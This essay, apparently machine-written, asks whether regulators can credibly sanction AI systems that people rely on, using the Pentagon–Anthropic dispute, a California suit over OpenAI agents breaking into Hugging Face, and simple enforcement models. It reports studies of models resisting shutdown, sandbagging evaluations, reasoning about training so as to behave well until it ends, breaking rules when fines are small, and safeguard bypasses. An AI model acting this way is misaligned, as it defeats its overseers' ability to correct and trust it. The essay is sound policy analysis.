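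In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). She allowed exemptions for critical national security work, but only where "no viable alternative exists" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). Some military users were slow to comply, and others prepared to return to Claude after the dispute. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor who thought Claude was the best model and found that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers.

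The deadline then moved. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, that started a new period of 180 days.

| Instruction | Deadline for removing Claude |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's statement, 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's memo, 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 29 September |

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude during these months while it tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

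Dependence on Claude therefore delayed the sanction but did not prevent it. A delay can make such a threat credible. Suppose losing Claude overnight would do the Pentagon 50 units of harm, and accepting Anthropic's conditions would do it 20. The Pentagon would not carry out an immediate ban, but it would carry out a delayed one if six months of work on replacements reduced the harm from a ban to 10. Rival suppliers made this possible, much as Sacks had argued about bankruptcy.

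Other explanations account for part of what happened. Officials presented the dispute as a matter of principle, so they may have thought that giving way would be far worse than any disruption. A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, had temporarily blocked most of the measures in March, shortly before Davies set her new deadline, and the change may have been partly a response to the lawsuit. The administration was also not united. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon was standing by the ban despite remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

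The law limited the sanction more than dependence on Anthropic did. On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down the designation she was reviewing, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

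Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In this argument, dependence is a reason for the sanction. The more the armed forces rely on a model, the more damage its maker could do by restricting it, and the more reason they have to replace a supplier they do not trust.

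The case provides little evidence of what a government would do if a sanction threatened to close an AI company. Anthropic said that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it had many other customers, and by November investors valued it at more than $1.5 trillion. The two courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished the company for its opinions, so the dispute is a doubtful example of a penalty for misconduct.

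### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may be a clearer test of a penalty for misconduct. In July, some of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

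The suit is less than three weeks old, so it shows only that California was willing to sue a company whose products many of its residents use. How much their reliance on those products matters will depend on what the state asks the court to do. OpenAI could pay a penalty or improve its safeguards without interrupting ChatGPT, so California would give up little by insisting on either. If the state tried to stop OpenAI from offering a service, it would have to consider the people and businesses that rely on that service, and OpenAI would have a strong incentive to remind the court of them.

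## Can a sanction on an AI system people rely on be believed?

California can seek a penalty from OpenAI without interrupting ChatGPT because the company and the service are separate targets. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which are software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task, are a third target. OpenAI could retrain or withdraw them while the company and ChatGPT kept running.

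| Target | Typical sanctions | What users lose | Who has a reason to behave better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Fines, lost government contracts, charges against managers | Nothing, if the service keeps running | Owners and managers |
| AI service | Suspension, or limits on its uses | Access, until they can switch | The company, which loses revenue |
| AI agent | Retraining, shutdown, loss of tools | Little, if another agent takes over | The company, and perhaps the agent |

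The argument that dependence on AI encourages misconduct needs four premises:

1. Stopping the system would cost the enforcer more than tolerating its misconduct.
2. The enforcer cannot bind itself to stop the system anyway.
3. The system or its maker foresees this.
4. That foresight makes the system or its maker behave worse.

### What it costs to stop a system

Dependence on AI can build up without anyone choosing it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society through many small steps, as AI takes over more human work and judgement. This would not require a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Each step would raise L, the loss from stopping the system, and the enforcer might not notice when its threat stopped being credible. A government that used AI to inspect companies and advise ministers would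 also find it harder to act against the company that supplied it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption affects L because, if the best models stopped improving, rivals could catch up and users would find it easier to leave any one supplier.

People can also lose the skills they would need to manage without a system. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

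Rivals can replace a sanctioned AI company only if they have room for its customers. Suppose three AI companies can each handle 100 units of work and each is handling 80. If a regulator stops one, its customers have 80 units to move and the other two have room for only 40. If several services run on the same model, a fault in that model may also make the obvious alternatives unusable.

Switching to another company's model can be technically easy, however. The Chinese company Zhipu AI lets anyone download its model GLM-5.3 and run it on their own computers. According to the model's information page, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu ran some of its tests inside Claude Code, a programming tool made by its competitor Anthropic. The page also mentions tests in which OpenAI's software kit connected to a local model server. A customer who wrote programs for one company's model may therefore need to change little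 in them to use another's.

The substitute may be less safe. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. About five months later, GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and was available to everyone. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits from this comparison. Their result still suggests that a regulator should include in L the risk that stopping a well-protected service will send some of its users to a poorly protected one.

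Stopping an AI system may not do the public much harm, mainly because a company can often change the model behind a service while customers keep using it. Regulators can seldom do this with a bank, whose bad loans stay on its books whoever runs it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that software companies routinely replace old, faulty versions of their products, and that the law lets them alter or delete an AI system they own. Suppose suspending a service would do the public 100 units of harm, tolerating its misconduct would do 30, and going back to last year's model would do 10. A regulator could then credibly threaten to make the company restore the old model, but not to suspend the service.

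Going back to the old model works if it does not have the same fault. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later ones, even though companies treat their current guidelines as provisional. OpenAI, for example, writes its guidelines for no more than three months ahead. If a fault has passed from one model to the next for several years, going back one version will not remove it.

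### Whether the enforcer can bind itself

Somebody usually has to act to carry out a threatened punishment, but software can impose it by default. Suppose a regulator licenses an AI agent to order a hospital's medicines for 30 days at a time. The agent loses access unless an inspector renews the licence, so it stops if officials argue or do nothing. This is a gentler version of Buchanan's exploding television set, which punished a thief without anyone having to decide to punish him.

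An expiring licence keeps delay or disagreement among officials from leaving the agent running, but it does not change what they want. If stopping the agent would cost 100 and renewing the licence would cost 30, they will renew it.

The enforcer must also be able to stop the system. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an analysis of legal orders to halt AI agents, discusses experiments in which models resisted shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues put an instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that take priority over anything a user types, and most models became more likely to resist. An instruction is only one influence on a model's output. But that output has no effect until another program carries it out, so engineers can build the stop into that program, where it works without the model's cooperation.

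Companies may also leave enforcement to other AI agents, which would have to be willing to punish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in games with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. Agents could join a group whose members could spend one token either to take three from another member or to give another member one.

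If all seven join that group, an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. The other six could cancel this gain by spending one token each, which would take 18 from the offender. People who had played an earlier version of the game gave about five punishments for every three rewards. Among the language models, DeepSeek-V3 gave about one punishment for every 20 rewards, and GPT-4o gave almost none, but both still kept cooperation fairly high. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, contributed about 5 of its 20 tokens on average. All of these models are old, so the experiment is better evidence that companies should test AI enforcers than that today's would be too lenient.

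### What companies and agents can foresee

An AI company's executives can find out how many hospitals or ministries rely on its service and read about earlier sanctions, so it is easy to believe that the company would foresee leniency. An AI agent could foresee it only if it worked out, or learned from what it read, that people need it too much to stop it.

Small language models do not seem to look that far ahead. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play a similar contribution game. They cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they kept cooperating in a round they knew was the last. Their contributions stayed flat or rose as the game went on, whereas people's contributions fall. But these models are small and old, and Teo cites Affonso (2026), a study of 25 models in which cooperation collapsed in the last round, as backward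 reasoning would predict.

Some recent models reason about how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026) found examples while reading transcripts of routine tests for Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* describes transcripts in which the model reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, even though the tests had not mentioned training or future models. Højmark and Newman think this habit probably grew out of reasoning about how tests are scored.

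In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, avoid being changed, and pursue those goals later.

A model's expectations can also be wrong. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that following every instruction, including dangerous ones, will earn it a reward. A threat influences such a model through what the model expects to happen, which may differ from what the enforcer intends.

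None of these studies reports a model reasoning that a regulator would spare it because people depended on it. There is therefore better evidence that agents can foresee the effects of training than that they can foresee leniency.

### Whether threats change what agents do

A threat deters misconduct only if behaving well makes the sanction less likely. Let q₁ be the chance of a sanction after misconduct, q₀ the chance without it, D what the agent would lose and g what it would gain by misbehaving. Misconduct is worthwhile if

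g > (q₁ − q₀)D.

Buchanan's idle recipient knows that the Samaritan will help whatever he does, so his chance of being punished is zero whether or not he works. Salib and Goldstein describe the opposite case, in which future AI systems can plan ahead and do most work at least as well as people, but have goals that partly conflict with their owners'. The owners will want to shut down or retrain such a system however it behaves, because a replacement could serve them better. Its chance of being punished is then close to 1 whether it behaves well or badly, so the threat of further punishment gives it no added reason to behave well.

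Suppose an agent would lose 10 if its company replaced it and would gain 3 by misbehaving. If the company replaces well-behaved agents 80% of the time and badly behaved ones 90% of the time, misbehaving adds only 1 to the agent's expected loss, which is less than the 3 it gains. A company that replaces its models every few months therefore weakens replacement as a threat, though it also makes replacement easier to carry out.

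The formula assumes that D is above zero, meaning the agent has goals that a sanction would frustrate. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a simple game for investigating this. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but if it picks 3 it must also undergo a shutdown, rated from 0 to 10 for length. A model that picks 3 when the shutdown is short and 2 when it is long is treating shutdown as something to avoid. But the points and the shutdown are both imaginary, so the model may only be playing along.

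Salib and Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. The systems would then have something to lose, so a court could fine one for a small offence and take more for a serious one.

Their argument begins with a game between humans and AI systems. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore better for each side whatever the other does. Trade makes peace more valuable. If it added 2,500 to what each side gets from peace, the total would be 5,500, and neither side would want to attack a peaceful partner. Each would still want to attack if it expected the other to, so the two sides also need a reason to trust each other.

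Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple promise never to shut down an AI system would be credible, because people could later gain by breaking it. People would be a predatory principal, like a government that breaks its promise of a patent. Contracts are easier to trust because both sides gain from each exchange and courts can enforce them one at a time. The argument would not apply to a system so powerful that it could defeat people at little risk or had nothing to gain from trade.

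Trade would also raise L. If people gained 200 from dealing with a system, they would lose that 200 by shutting it down, which would make the threat of shutdown less credible. Salib and Goldstein accept that a society might find it hard to remove AI systems once they had strong legal rights, but they expect people to unite against them after a frightening attack. People seem less likely to unite after a series of smaller offences. For those, fines paid from the system's own property would be more useful than a threat of shutdown, because the system could keep working.

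### Experiments with penalties and protection

Agents can respond to a penalty even if somebody else would pay it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 language models to buy toner for a company. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The company would pay any fine.

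When the instructions stated the rule firmly and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. When Okamoto and colleagues added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the instructions said an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

This fits a simple calculation. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so a $2,400 fine is not enough to deter it unless an audit is certain. A $7,200 fine is enough if the chance of an audit is above one third. Mentioning a weak penalty seems to have made the fine a price for breaking the rule.

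OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash did not make this calculation and complied every time under the firm rule, with or without the small fine.

News that a regulator had fined another company also affected compliance. When the rule was less firmly worded and the fine small, it raised compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8% to 92%. News that another company had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two of the 12 models. Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination just 25 times, so the percentages are rough. Even so, the experiment is some of the best evidence that visible leniency can make an agent behave worse. It also suggests that a government can influence an agent by fining the company that uses it, whether or not the agent cares what happens to itself.

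Language models also take promised protection into account. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) reports a simulation of the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank in which language models played the depositors. About 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew their money, compared with 35% of insured ones. Deposit insurance is meant to discourage withdrawals, so the result is not evidence of carelessness. The models may have learned about the real run during training.

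In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested whether agents could prevent a bank run by making binding promises. Fifteen depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw, and the bank could survive if enough of them stayed. The bank failed in 77% of the games, but this fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. Promises worked best when many agents made them early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank.

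The software enforced every promise, so no agent had to judge whether another would keep its promises. Fu and colleagues add that *CoopEval* (2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation between AI agents, found contracts and mediation particularly effective among capable models. These results support restricting in advance what agents can do, but they do not show how agents would respond to an enforcer that might not carry out its threats.

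Even a credible threat may lead an agent to hide its conduct instead of improving it. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing some of its capabilities.

### How entrenched systems could spread without a plan

Dependence could protect bad systems even if no company or agent expected leniency. Suppose there are 100 AI services, half of them easy to replace, and one service in five does serious harm each year. Regulators withdraw the offenders that are easy to replace and only warn the others. After five years, about 16 of the 50 easily replaced services are left, along with all 50 of the others, so about three quarters of the remaining services are hard to replace. New services would slow this process, but it would continue as long as regulators were more lenient towards the services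 people needed most.

Training could also make a model harder to withdraw. A company that rewards a model for pleasing its users may reinforce flattery or apparent affection, which would make users more attached to the model, as some were to GPT-4o. If Forethought is right that behaviour carries over from one model to the next, later models may behave the same way even after the company changes its guidelines.

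Penalties can also work by changing what a system learns, even if it cannot foresee or understand a threat. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which simple programs setting prices for competing platforms learned to keep their prices high together. The researchers then penalised any program whose price rose above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as they increased the penalty.

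A company willing to retrain an agent can therefore avoid much of the credibility problem. But it can penalise only the misconduct it detects, so training may favour misconduct that is harder to detect. A model that reasons about training as GLM-5.3 does might also behave well until training ends.

### As dependence grows

The first numerical example can show how growing dependence changes the enforcer's choice. A failure is now serious misconduct by an AI service, and a rescue is leaving the service running, which causes further harm that the enforcer counts as a loss of 30. As before, care cuts the chance of misconduct from 50% to 10%.

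| Cost of stopping the service (L) | What the enforcer prefers after misconduct | Its average cost if it cannot bind itself | Its average cost if it binds itself to stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Stop the service | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | Leave it running | 15 | 10 |
| 200 | Leave it running | 15 | 20 |

At 25, the service might be a new chatbot with several close rivals. At 100, businesses might have built their work around it and need weeks to move to another. At 200, hospitals and payment systems might be unable to operate without it. The four-premise argument fits the middle row best, because the enforcer would gain from a believable threat but cannot make one. In the bottom row, the enforcer should not want to bind itself to stopping the service.

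The table leaves out harm that the misconduct does before anyone can respond. Call this harm h. The enforcer suffers it after every incident, whether or not it stops the service, so binding itself is worthwhile if

0.1(L + h) < 0.5(30 + h), or L < 150 + 4h.

If h is 20, the boundary rises from 150 to 230, so a binding threat is worth making even when L is 200. A binding threat therefore stays worthwhile at higher levels of dependence when the system can do more immediate harm. The harm does not make the threat easier to believe, because the enforcer can no longer undo h when it decides whether to stop the service.

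### Remedies that keep the service running

Tested substitutes, portable data and continuity plans all reduce L, but they may work only in combination. Suppose the public loses 10 for each day that customers are without a service. Customers need five days to transfer their records, four to test a rival and one to switch, so L is 100. If the law requires the company to keep records in a form that rivals can use, L falls to 50. If customers have instead tested a rival in advance, L falls to 60. Neither change alone makes the threat credible, because the loss from leaving the service running is only 30. With both changes L is 10, and the enforcer will stop the service.

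A continuity plan could let an independent operator run the existing model for a few months while customers move elsewhere. This would help if the company had misbehaved, for example by hiding safety problems. If the model itself was dangerous, the operator might need to run an older version or a rival's model instead. Officials also have to trust the plan, as the Swiss authorities' treatment of Credit Suisse's plan showed. Customers could practise by switching to the substitute for one day a year, which would also preserve some of the skills they need to work without the usual service. The substitute would need its own safety tests, because it might have weaker safeguards than the model it replaced.

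Graduated restrictions let an enforcer penalize an agent without stopping it completely. Idowu and colleagues suggest taking away an agent's tools, memory or channels of communication. A platform could also limit an agent to low-value transactions, exclude it for a time or ban it permanently. Idowu and colleagues warn that overly harsh penalties may stop agents from cooperating in useful ways.

Penalties that increase steadily may work better than those that start at a threshold. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tests this on an online market where language models act as merchants and a bad reputation reduces their sales. One merchant had instructions to lie as much as it could without triggering a penalty. A rule that reacted only when complaints crossed a threshold let the merchant do about twice as much damage as one that penalised every complaint above the normal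 level. The threshold gave the merchant time to make dishonest sales between penalties.

Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could also evade a sanction by slightly altering a banned "Model A" and releasing it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Regulators could prevent this by attaching the record to the company and applying the restriction to any model derived from the banned one.

Penalizing the company while leaving the service running can work even when people depend heavily on it. In the first numerical example, a fine of 5 for carelessness was enough to make the entity careful. The same fine would work here, and the enforcer would lose 3 on average whether L is 100 or 200, which is less than it would lose in either case by committing to stop the service.

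The enforcer must be able to prove carelessness, which may be hard with AI. Idowu and colleagues note that investigators can rarely trace an agent's conduct to a particular part of its training. A regulator could instead require specific tests and records in advance, and fine a company that failed to produce them.

### When punishment comes too late

These remedies give reason for optimism. L depends partly on choices that companies, customers and governments can still make, and a company can replace a faulty model far more easily than a regulator can repair a failed bank. Where several suppliers compete and older versions still work, better rules could restore much of the incentive to be careful.

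But the remedies assume that the company can control its system and that the enforcer can still respond after an incident. Suppose an incident of misconduct does irreversible harm of 1,000. Even if a credible fine makes every company careful, 10% will still have an incident, for an average harm of 100 per company. Better testing that cut the chance to 1% would reduce the average harm to 10. A fine could encourage the company to do the testing, but no sanction could undo the harm if the tests missed something. If the company had lost control of the system, a fine would no longer influence what the system did.

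At that level of dependence and danger, safety has to rest on the system's values or on measures that prevent misconduct. The models that obeyed Okamoto and colleagues' regulation regardless of the fine show that training can produce compliance that does not depend on the threat of a penalty. But that compliance was fragile. No model complied more than 9% of the time when the rule was worded less firmly, the fine was small and an employee said the purchase was urgent. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, but GPT-OSS-120B only to 45%. Standard safety tests and developers' descriptions of how they trained the models did not predict which models would keep complying.

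Okamoto and colleagues recommend checking every transaction and sending urgent requests to a person. When models broke the rule in their experiments, 96% of their explanations mentioned it, so a reviewer who read the explanations could catch most violations. Catching the other 4% would require an automatic check on the purchase itself. A hospital could similarly let an agent recommend a drug order while another program blocks any dose above a safe limit.

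Regulators should demand such precautions before L becomes large. When L is 25, a regulator can credibly refuse to let a service expand into another thousand hospitals until those hospitals have tested a way to manage without it. Once they depend on the service, a threat to remove it for lack of a backup would be as hard to believe as any other threat to stop it.
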